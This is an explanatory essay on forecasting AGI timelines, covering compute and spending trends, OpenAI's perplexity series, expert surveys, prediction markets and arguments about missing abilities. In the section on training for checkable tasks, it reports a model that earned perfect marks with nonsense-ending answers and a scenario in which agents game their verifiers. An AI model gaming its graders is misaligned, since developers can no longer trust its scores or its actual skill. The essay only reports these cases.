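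Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. At the same rate, it would reach $14 billion in 2030 and $80 billion in 2032. Data centres cost far more than any single run. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together reported roughly $400 billion of capital spending for 2025, more than 1% of US GDP. If that grew 70% a year for five years, it would reach $5.7 trillion, nearly a fifth of the present US economy. Revenue from AI could justify much more spending than today's, but it could not justify this rate of growth for long.

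The physical limits look less immediate. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI considered power, chip production, training data and delays in moving data between chips. They concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's, would be feasible by 2030. Power and chips were the tightest constraints. A single campus might get 1 to 5 gigawatts, and a network of sites 2 to 45. Chip factories might supply the equivalent of 20 million to 400 million Nvidia H100 processors, with advanced packaging and high-speed memory the main limits on supply. These ranges are wide, and the study estimates what companies could build, not what they would be willing to pay for.

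One argument for a slowdown after about 2027 is based on the spending figures. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected training computation to keep growing at the same pace until 2026, when AI companies would finish their first 1-gigawatt campuses. To stay on trend after that, the companies would need campuses several times as large every year or two, each with its own power supply and financing.

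In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how long slower growth in computing power could delay AI progress. Time horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If research on algorithms also depends on computing power, they argue, growth in horizons must be proportional to growth in computing power. They then applied this model to OpenAI's projections of its own computing power, in which growth slows. In one case, models reach a one-month horizon at 80% success seven years later than the trend line implies. The model assumes that AI systems will not speed up research enough to make up for the missing computing power, though many forecasters of rapid progress expect that they will.

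According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations in training, many of them far less. If training computation had grown 5× a year since GPT-4, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 operations by early 2026, at least 25 times as much. Claude models nevertheless set records that year. Anthropic's largest models may be exceptions, but the company clearly made much of its progress without following the trend in training computation. This supports the view that progress can outlast the spending boom, but it also makes progress harder to predict from computation.

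### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

One reason for the mismatch is that companies now use a large share of their computation after pretraining, especially for reinforcement learning. In ChinaTalk's *The AI Attention War* (2025), the researcher Nathan Lambert said OpenAI had increased this computation tenfold for o3, and that people on its reinforcement learning teams expected it to cost at least as much as pretraining.

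*METR Time Horizons* argues that scaling up reinforcement learning is cheap only while it takes a small share of the budget. If it takes 1%, raising it tenfold adds 9% to the total. If it takes half, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord (2025) estimated in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that companies had already increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training costs. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by nearly as much, which nobody can afford. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* similarly considers this scale-up a one-time gain, and estimates that it moved the long-run trend in time horizons forward by less than a year.

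Companies can also use more computation each time a model answers, by letting it reason for longer. Governments had built rules around training computation, and Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this shift would undermine them. The shift also complicates forecasts based on training computation, because two systems with identical pretraining can differ greatly in ability, and the cost of the better one may come mainly from running it.

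Ord also suspects that much recent progress depends on increasingly expensive answers. If a model completes longer tasks only because its users pay for far more reasoning, the trend will end when the model costs more than a person. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes his suspicion, and a comment there suggests comparing the doubling time of the cost per task with that of the time horizon. People also charge more for longer tasks, so if the horizon and the cost both quadruple, the model is as cheap relative to human labour as before. Ord's worry would apply only if costs doubled faster than horizons.

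It is hard to tell how much each of these inputs contributed to progress. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, longer answers and models trained to reason step by step all arrived within a few months of one another, around the acceleration of 2024. A forecaster who expects one of them to run out therefore cannot tell from the trend how much progress would be lost.

### OpenAI's pretraining-perplexity series

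In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Until then, outsiders could only guess at progress in pretraining. Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models.

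OpenAI measured log-perplexity, another name for loss, on internal code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a 2026 model about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

Most of the fall in pretraining loss came at the end of the series. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by nearly 30 points over that period, so OpenAI's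 progress in those years must have come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning, reasoning and other work after pretraining.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and to a lesser extent to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, that METR should have treated a one-off catch-up as the default explanation. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026 and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power within about six months. OpenAI's explanation is compatible with this. Loss fell by very roughly 0.06 a year on average over the whole series, and if the acceleration was a catch-up, the decline should return towards a similar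 rate once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

According to Mowshowitz, Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out dataset is small. Others asked whether OpenAI had corrected for the change in how it splits text into tokens that came with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some progress in 2024, but it would not create a sharp fall in 2026. The choice of text matters more, because a model trained more heavily on code would improve on this dataset without improving equally on other writing.

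For the same reasons, companies cannot simply compare their scores. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports this objection from Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, and a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove accuracy. Microsoft could make one direct comparison because it had OpenAI's dataset and used the same tokens. Its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman suggested measuring loss per byte of text in future, a measure that does not depend on how each company splits words.

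Anthropic answered on 4 December with its own loss curve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but a flawed basis for a limit. According to IT之家, his main evidence is a comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

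| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points in ability. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below both reasoning models, so a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

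Pachocki concedes that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining, but he values it because new abilities have emerged as it fell. He reports that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and he expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know which. A model at 0.76 could reach that range in five to six months at the 2026 rate, or in about three years at the earlier rate. But he writes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz adds that mathematical ability and loss could have improved together without one causing the other, since nearly everything about AI was improving.

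The series is even harder to convert into effective compute because the floor is unknown. If the part of the loss above the floor shrinks with the exponent of 0.15 from Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 on OpenAI's code took about 20 times as much effective compute with a floor of 0.5, but about 3,500 times as much with a floor of 0.7.

The index gives a partial check on how much the acceleration mattered. Record scores on Epoch AI's public version stayed close to a straight line up to September 2026, with no acceleration comparable to the sevenfold one in loss. Reinforcement learning may have slowed as pretraining sped up, or the benchmarks may respond only weakly to better pretraining. OpenAI could help distinguish these explanations by publishing the index scores of successive base models after the same amount of reinforcement learning.

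## Expert surveys, forecasting panels and prediction platforms

A trend line follows one quantity, such as loss or time horizon. Forecasting AGI requires combining several trends and judging questions that no trend line covers, such as how long investors will keep funding AI or whether skill on tests will carry over to jobs. Surveys, panels and forecasting platforms gather these judgements from many people.

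In a one-off survey, an organisation writes to thousands of researchers, who each answer once. Their answers can reveal obstacles that a chart of past scores would miss. A standing panel keeps the same members and sends them new questions regularly, so a change in the results is more likely to reflect members changing their minds. Some panels also include superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for people who are unusually good at predicting events, whatever their profession. On an open platform such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast and revise it at any time, so the combined forecast can reflect news within days.

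### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It treats anyone who recently published at a leading AI venue as an expert, so a specialist in robot arms counts as much as someone who trains language models. The first two surveys covered two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and those since 2023 have covered five conferences and a journal.

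The surveys ask about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" is reached when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance of each.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
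|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates up to 2023 come from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake.

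These dates come from averaging all the respondents' forecasts, not from taking the middle respondent's answer. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a smooth probability curve to each person's pairs, averages the curves and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. If three researchers put the chance of a milestone by 2045 at 95%, 45% and 10%, the average is 50% and the combined date is 2045, although two of the three think the milestone will probably come later. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, reports a median answer of 100 years until full automation, while the averaged curve gives 120. Part of that difference may come from how the question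 was asked, since only some respondents answered in years.

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 18 years earlier in about two and a half years. The 2023 survey covered a wider range of venues, but this doesn't explain that year's jump, because NeurIPS and ICML authors gave very similar answers to everyone else. Forecasts for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average between 2022 and 2023, while the date for every task moved 13 years earlier. Respondents evidently did not work out the date for every task from their forecasts for narrower ones.

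Some forecasts move later just because time passes. Platt's Law, named after Charles Platt, is the observation that people always seem to predict transformative AI about 30 years ahead. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Scott Alexander compared the narrower milestones in the 2016 and 2022 surveys and found that the typical predicted date had moved three years later over the six years between them. That is halfway between keeping the same date and always predicting the same number of years ahead.

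AI Impacts collected the survey answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. When they answered, respondents had not seen METR's first chart of time horizons, GPT-5 or any model released in 2026, so the survey's forecast of 2042 is a poor guide to what researchers think now.

### Two wordings, 69 years apart

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation (full automation) is 69 years later than the date for every task (high-level machine intelligence). Occupations are made up of tasks, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts assigns its questions at random, so the gap is unlikely to come from differences between the people who answered each one.

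Economic deployment, the explanation Sarma and colleagues give, doesn't fit the wording, because both definitions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway.

The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest occupation to automate will probably give a later date for automating all of them. The question about tasks was also the only one that told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap.

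A smaller change in the wording also had a large effect. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the years in which they would give a milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. It asked the other half for the chance by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. In 2023, answers to the first version put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, and answers to the second put it 34 years away. AI Impacts also asked respondents what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own field had come since they joined it. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 years. Depending on the question, answers from one community of experts in a single month implied anything from 17 to 93 years for roughly the same event.

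The most likely explanation is that most respondents had no settled date in mind and made one up when asked. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines would arrive. Alexander compares their answers to a 2010 poll in which more people supported letting "gays" serve in the military than supported letting "homosexuals" serve.

If a question's wording can move the forecast date by decades, the date is weak evidence. Comparisons between editions of the AI Impacts survey are stronger evidence, because the questions stay almost identical and much of the wording's effect should cancel out. From 2022 to 2024, the date moved 18 years earlier for tasks and 66 years earlier for occupations. Researchers clearly came to expect faster progress, even if neither 2042 nor 2098 deserves much trust. News reports usually give only the earlier of the two dates. AI Impacts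 did the same in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* and described its own omission as biased.

### Who answers, and who is missing

People who choose to take a survey may think differently from those who don't. To limit this bias, AI Impacts paid respondents and described the topic of its 2023 survey only as "the future of AI progress". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, about 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so respondents did not leave in large numbers when they saw what the survey was about.

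The organisation also looked up details of people who had not replied. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were only 84% as likely as average to take part, and those who took part expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. Correcting for this would make the combined date earlier, though probably not by much.

A larger gap in the sample is the staff of the leading AI companies, who publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts recruits. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The academics were more sceptical that automating AI research would cause explosive growth, so leaving out company staff probably makes the surveys' forecast dates later.

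It is less clear whether including company researchers would make the dates more accurate. They see unreleased models and internal measurements, but they often own shares, their employers raise money on the promise of rapid progress, and people who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to take these jobs. Some leaders of the frontier companies expect AGI within one to four years, according to Sarma and colleagues. Outsiders can't tell how much of that expectation comes from private information. The best check is to ask insiders for short-term predictions that others can score.

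In October 2026 the news site Cybernews informally polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI, including papers without peer review. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, says that 22% thought AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. Yet 52% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The choice of respondents and definition can affect such results, and the sample is too small to show much about the field, but the answers suggest that researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists as well as when it might arrive.

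### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and other experts every month and compares their forecasts with those of the general public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Economists know more than most computer scientists about how quickly firms adopt new technology, though they may know little about training language models. FRI also questions experienced forecasters and later scores the predictions, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article.

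In spring 2026 FRI asked about AGI, which it defined as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. FRI reported the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

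These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which makes the forecasts look more certain than they are. A panellist who gives an 80% chance of AGI this century, and a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 if it arrives this century, gives only a 40% overall chance of AGI by 2050. Her overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens after 2050. She also leaves a 20% chance of no agreed AGI before 2100. One panellist's forecast is therefore spread over most of a century, even without any disagreement between panellists.

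The superforecasters' date is only three years earlier than the experts'. If experts gave late dates mainly because they were unskilled at forecasting, the two groups should have differed more. But superforecasters with little technical knowledge may have relied on what experts say, in which case their agreement adds little evidence.

Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of LEAP forecasts. The experts predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public predicted 10%. But the median expert expected much less progress than the leaders of the top AI companies did.

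### Metaculus

Metaculus computes its main forecast as an average weighted by each user's past accuracy, so it doesn't need to decide in advance who is an expert. This weighting works best for questions that resolve quickly, because a good record on elections or product launches may not carry over to AGI. Metaculus forecasts on AI questions have been more accurate than a simple statistical baseline, though by a smaller margin than on other subjects.

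The site has two popular questions about AGI. As Alexander described them in 2023, the easier one, on "weakly general" AI, requires a system to pass the SAT, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder one requires a system to have expert knowledge of every field, pass job interviews for programmers and build a Lego set. Both also require the system to explain its choices and pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human.

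Grace and colleagues give the Metaculus median for AGI as 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. By early 2026 it was about 2033, and on 26 July 2026 the median on the harder question was October 2032, with about 1,900 forecasters. If all these figures refer to the same question, the date moved eight years earlier in two years and then slightly later. The medians put AGI about six years away in both 2025 and mid-2026.

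METR's time horizons grew quickly over the same period, so that pause is surprising if forecasters are expected to follow the charts. Users may already have expected that growth when they gave dates around 2031. They may also think that the remaining requirements, such as the Lego set, depend little on software skill. In July 2026, the forecast for the easier question was August 2028, so changing the requirements moved the date by about four years on the same platform.

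### What averaging can and cannot fix

Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and that specialists in other fields have often predicted poorly. Alexander found, for example, that the 2022 respondents expected it to be years before AI could do several tasks that ChatGPT completed within months. The usual defence of such surveys is that a group's average can be accurate even when its members are not, because their errors cancel out.

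The errors cancel only if they are independent. Suppose each forecast has a typical error of σ years, and the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ. The average of *n* forecasts then has a typical error of

σ × √(1/n + ρ(1 − 1/n))

If individual errors have a standard deviation (σ) of 15 years and are uncorrelated, the average of 1,580 responses would typically be off by less than five months. With a correlation of 0.3 between respondents' errors, it would be off by about eight years. Ten respondents with the same correlation would do almost as well, with a typical error of nine years. Beyond the first few dozen people, adding respondents mostly gives a more precise measure of the group's opinion and barely makes the forecast more accurate.

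AI Impacts' comparison of wordings directly shows an error that respondents share. Hundreds of people answered each version of the question about tasks, yet the two averages were 17 years apart. Having the same training, news and few charts can also bias everyone's answers in the same direction, and changing the wording would not reveal that. Adding economists and superforecasters to a panel may therefore help more than adding another thousand machine learning researchers.

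### Why panels and trend extrapolators disagree by decades

Alexander has also published his own forecast in *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He relies mainly on METR's trend and gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The table compares this with the group forecasts.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Easier list of tests | 2028 |
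| Metaculus, July 2026 | Harder list of tests | 2032 |
| Alexander | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every task | 2042 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 |

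The dates differ partly because the forecasts define their milestones differently. The date for "every occupation" depends on the hardest one for AI to do, while Alexander's milestone can be met when AI still cannot do one knowledge-work job in ten. He also distinguishes what AI can do from what it is used for, and gives a 50% chance that AI would be doing half of knowledge-work jobs less than ten years after reaching his milestone. A panellist who expects AI to be doing half of office work in the mid-2040s may therefore disagree with him very little.

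But definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, because some milestones with harder requirements have earlier dates. AI Impacts' question about tasks includes physical work, which LEAP's definition leaves out, yet its date is earlier. Metaculus' question requires a system to assemble Lego, yet its date is 15 years before that of LEAP's superforecasters. These comparisons are imperfect, since LEAP asks for better performance than most professionals manage and the groups answered different questions, but the forecasters must still disagree partly about what will happen.

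The exact doubling time can hardly explain why someone who accepts METR's measurements would expect AGI in 2050. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours in February 2026. A 40-year career is about 80,000 working hours, which is only 12.7 doublings more. At seven months per doubling, the slowest of METR's estimates, an AI system would reach a career-long horizon in mid-2033. To delay even a one-month horizon until 2050, the doubling time would have to average more than six years. Someone with this view must therefore think that the trend will break, or that very long horizons on METR's kind of task would still leave AI far short of professionals in many occupations.

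Alexander says his dates could be too early because of a shortage of computing power around 2028, a lack of training data at the top of the human range, and AI systems' poor long-term memory. He calls the effect of AI on AI research one of the biggest gaps in his model. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey were cautious about that effect. Their median answer was a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance within 30 years. Forecasters who expect AI systems to speed up research well before they can do every task will predict earlier dates, even if they read the charts the same way.

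A panel could find out which of these disagreements matters most by asking conditional questions. FRI could ask its members when they would expect AGI if some AI system reached a one-month horizon by the end of 2028. Panellists who then moved their forecast from 2050 to the early 2030s mainly doubt that the trend will last. Those who stayed at 2050 doubt that the horizon measures what AGI requires, so further growth along METR's trend would do little to change their minds.

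## Qualitative arguments from mechanisms, missing abilities, analogies and scenarios

A forecaster who doubts that METR's trend will last, or that it measures what AGI requires, needs a reason from outside the chart. Such reasons are qualitative arguments about how AI systems learn, what they still cannot do, or how quickly earlier technologies spread. Few of these arguments produce a date on their own, but they help a forecaster decide which trend to extend and how far. A scenario combines many of them in a dated story about the coming years.

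### Training on tasks that a program can check

The main argument from mechanism concerns reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. Its premises are:

- Reinforcement learning improves a model at any task that the model sometimes gets right and a program can grade.
- Programming, mathematics and much of research engineering consist of such tasks.
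- AI companies can still train on many more of these tasks, and on much longer ones.

The conclusion is that progress in these fields should stay fast.

The model has to succeed sometimes because it learns from the difference between good and bad attempts. A company has it try a task many times, grades each attempt and adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries will produce about ten successes to learn from in 10,000 attempts. If it never succeeds, training has nothing to reinforce, and developers have to start with easier tasks or give credit for partial solutions. Automatic grading keeps the cost down, since a person spending ten minutes on each attempt would need about 80 working years to grade a million.

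Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, relied on this mechanism when he began planning AI 2027. His co-author Eli Lifland described the reasoning to Filan in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP. In 2024, AI systems seemed good at most things except long-horizon agency, which means making progress over many steps by breaking up a problem, noticing mistakes and changing approach. Companies had done little training aimed at this skill, so Kokotajlo thought that increasing that training by a few powers of ten might be enough.

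The agents of 2025 did come from such training, but on mathematics, coding and web research problems. He had instead expected companies to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, as he told Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

Predicting that AI will automate AI research also assumes that skill at checkable tasks carries over to work that no program can grade. AI 2027 includes a gap between the two. In the scenario text that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a fictional model in January 2027 is nearly as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, but at choosing what to study it only matches the 25th percentile of scientists at the company that built it.

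Skill could carry over because planning and error-correction help with almost any long task. Developers can also try to grade judgement by having a second model score the work, but the first model may learn to get high scores for bad work. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 about a model in training that got perfect marks for mathematical solutions ending in strings of nonsense letters. *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes one called "The Plateau", in which agents learn to game their automatic verifiers instead of mastering their tasks.

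METR's November 2026 results suggest that some skill carries over from checkable tasks to others, since models improved at designing AI evaluations, a task no program can grade. But companies may have trained the models for such work in other ways. A company could run a cleaner test by giving one of two identical models extra training on checkable tasks, then asking experts to compare the two models' research proposals without telling them which model wrote which.

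Some research is checkable but takes too much computation for mass trial and error. A program can easily check the result of an experiment on a new training method, because the result is a number, the loss. But if each experiment occupies thousands of chips for a week, no company can run 10,000 of them to find out which ideas work. The mechanism therefore better supports a forecast of rapid progress in writing and debugging research code than a forecast of rapid progress in choosing experiments.

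In *My response to AI 2027*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) wonders whether people are repeating a mistake made when calculators spread. Calculators quickly automated one important kind of thinking, but other kinds were not automated soon after. The comparison is imperfect because a calculator performs a fixed set of operations, while the same training method has improved language models at many different tasks. The comparison would fit much better if that method turned out to work only on tasks where a program can check the answer.

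### Abilities that current systems lack

Sceptics often argue that AGI requires some ability that people have and current AI systems lack, and that more training of the present kind will not supply it. AGI would then require an invention, and nobody can predict the date of an invention by extending a trend line. Most of the disagreement is about whether present methods can supply the ability and, if they can't, how long the invention would take.

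In the same interview, Karpathy estimated that AGI was about a decade away and named learning on the job as one of the missing abilities. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. It can use what is in its context, the text it is currently processing, but it does not retain a correction for the next project, whereas a new employee would. This matters more as tasks get longer, because someone who has worked on a project for months relies on knowledge that nobody wrote down.

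Companies can work around the problem with notes, search tools and software that manages the context. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's context-management features, which shows how much such software can help. But the benchmark's puzzles are much shorter than jobs, so the result does not show that notes can replace months of experience. AI 2027 assumes a more direct solution, in which the fictional company updates its model's parameters every day from January 2027.

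Karpathy's other concern is reliability. He led Tesla's self-driving work for five years and came to think that each additional "nine", as in going from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before. If so, an impressive demonstration can come many years before a product that people can trust.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has given a mathematical argument that language models cannot become reliable. A model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, and these errors are independent, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is

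(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of one in 1,000 tokens, the chance of finishing without an error is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000. Yet reasoning models often become more accurate when they write more. The formula fails for them because they can correct many of their errors. A model that notices and repairs 99 of every 100 mistakes has an effective error rate of one in 100,000, and its chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an uncorrected error is 90%. Whether long tasks are feasible depends heavily on error correction, which Kokotajlo expected models to learn with more training.

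LeCun also argues that intelligent systems need a model of the physical world that predicts the consequences of their actions, and that text alone is a poor source for one. If he is right, household robots will take longer to develop, but it is less clear why automating programming would also take longer.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks handle cases like those in their training data well and unfamiliar cases badly, and that adding more data won't eliminate these errors. He favours combining neural networks with symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules. Recent evidence is mixed. GPT-6 Astra's lower score on the version of ExploitBench without historical vulnerabilities fits his view, unless the new tasks were harder. However, AI systems have now solved every problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier. Many current systems also run code or use proof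 checkers, and Marcus counts such combinations in favour of his approach. Companies added these tools without abandoning language models, so even if he is right about the weakness of neural networks, it could delay progress very little.

In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a reply to AI 2027, the programmer Lunt (2025) argues that language models lack the ability to think deeply because of their design. He describes deep thinking as the unconscious mind making new and useful connections, while shallow thinking covers recall and step-by-step logic. He thinks language models have improved only at shallow thinking, and that good jokes, business ideas and scientific breakthroughs need deep thinking.

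Part of his evidence is that GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it cannot perform more than about 96 operations in sequence before it writes the next token. His example is the Collatz procedure, which halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. The procedure takes 111 steps to get from 27 to 1, too many for a single pass through the model. But a model can write down the result of each step and continue from there.

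Lunt grants that written reasoning helps, but he exaggerates when he says that the model's working memory is wiped after every token. A transformer keeps the intermediate results it computed for earlier tokens, and later computations can use them. However, results from its last layers can return to its first layers only through the token it writes, which carries less than 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. This is a bottleneck, but it does not follow from the design alone that scientific discoveries are ruled out. Lunt acknowledges that he is guessing from his experience with coding problems. He also makes dated predictions, including that AI will not outperform most AI researchers or programmers by the end of 2027.

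The usual reply to all these critics is that AI has overcome earlier supposed barriers. For example, ChatGPT soon did several tasks that respondents to AI Impacts' 2022 survey had expected to be years away. Even Kokotajlo predicted in 2021 that models in 2024 would mostly get distracted when they wrote notes to themselves, sometimes ending in gibberish. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to reason in writing.

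The reply is fair when someone said that a particular method could never do a particular task and that method then did it. When companies had to add something new, such as training models to reason, the critics were right that something was missing and only misjudged how long it would take to add. Forecasters care mainly about timing, so the reply still has some force in those cases.

Counting only the barriers that fell is unfair. Karpathy recalls a nearly perfect ride in a self-driving car around 2014, but companies then spent many more years making such cars reliable enough to run without a driver. A fair record would list the barriers that critics named in advance, including those still standing, and how long each has lasted. It would also note which milestone each one blocks. AI systems may need to learn on the job before they can run a research project for a year, but they don't need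 to drive or tell good jokes.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

In arguments from analogy, forecasters predict the course of AI from what happened with earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet. Both technologies transformed society and they still call them "normal", so the word does not imply that AI will have little effect. They present the phrase as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it, and a reader can accept the description without accepting the prediction.

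*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that AI's impact depends more on barriers to deployment than on raw capability. Anyone can open an AI tool today, but fitting it into an organisation's work takes time. The paper argues that general-purpose technologies took decades to change the economy because organisations had to change first, and that AI requires similar changes, so its effects will also take decades.

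The history of electrification supports the claim about organisations. Steam-powered factories had one large engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. At first, many owners replaced the engine with one large electric motor and left the rest alone. Productivity rose much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. The need for this reorganisation is partly why the gains took so long.

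A hospital or a bank may need a reorganisation of that kind before it gets much out of AI. But the analogy is about how AI gets used, while capability forecasts predict what the systems can do. Slow adoption would delay the effects on jobs and economic growth without necessarily slowing the rise in METR's time horizons. It would slow that rise indirectly if disappointing sales led investors to cut spending on computing power, or if AI companies could teach their systems certain skills only by watching them work in real organisations.

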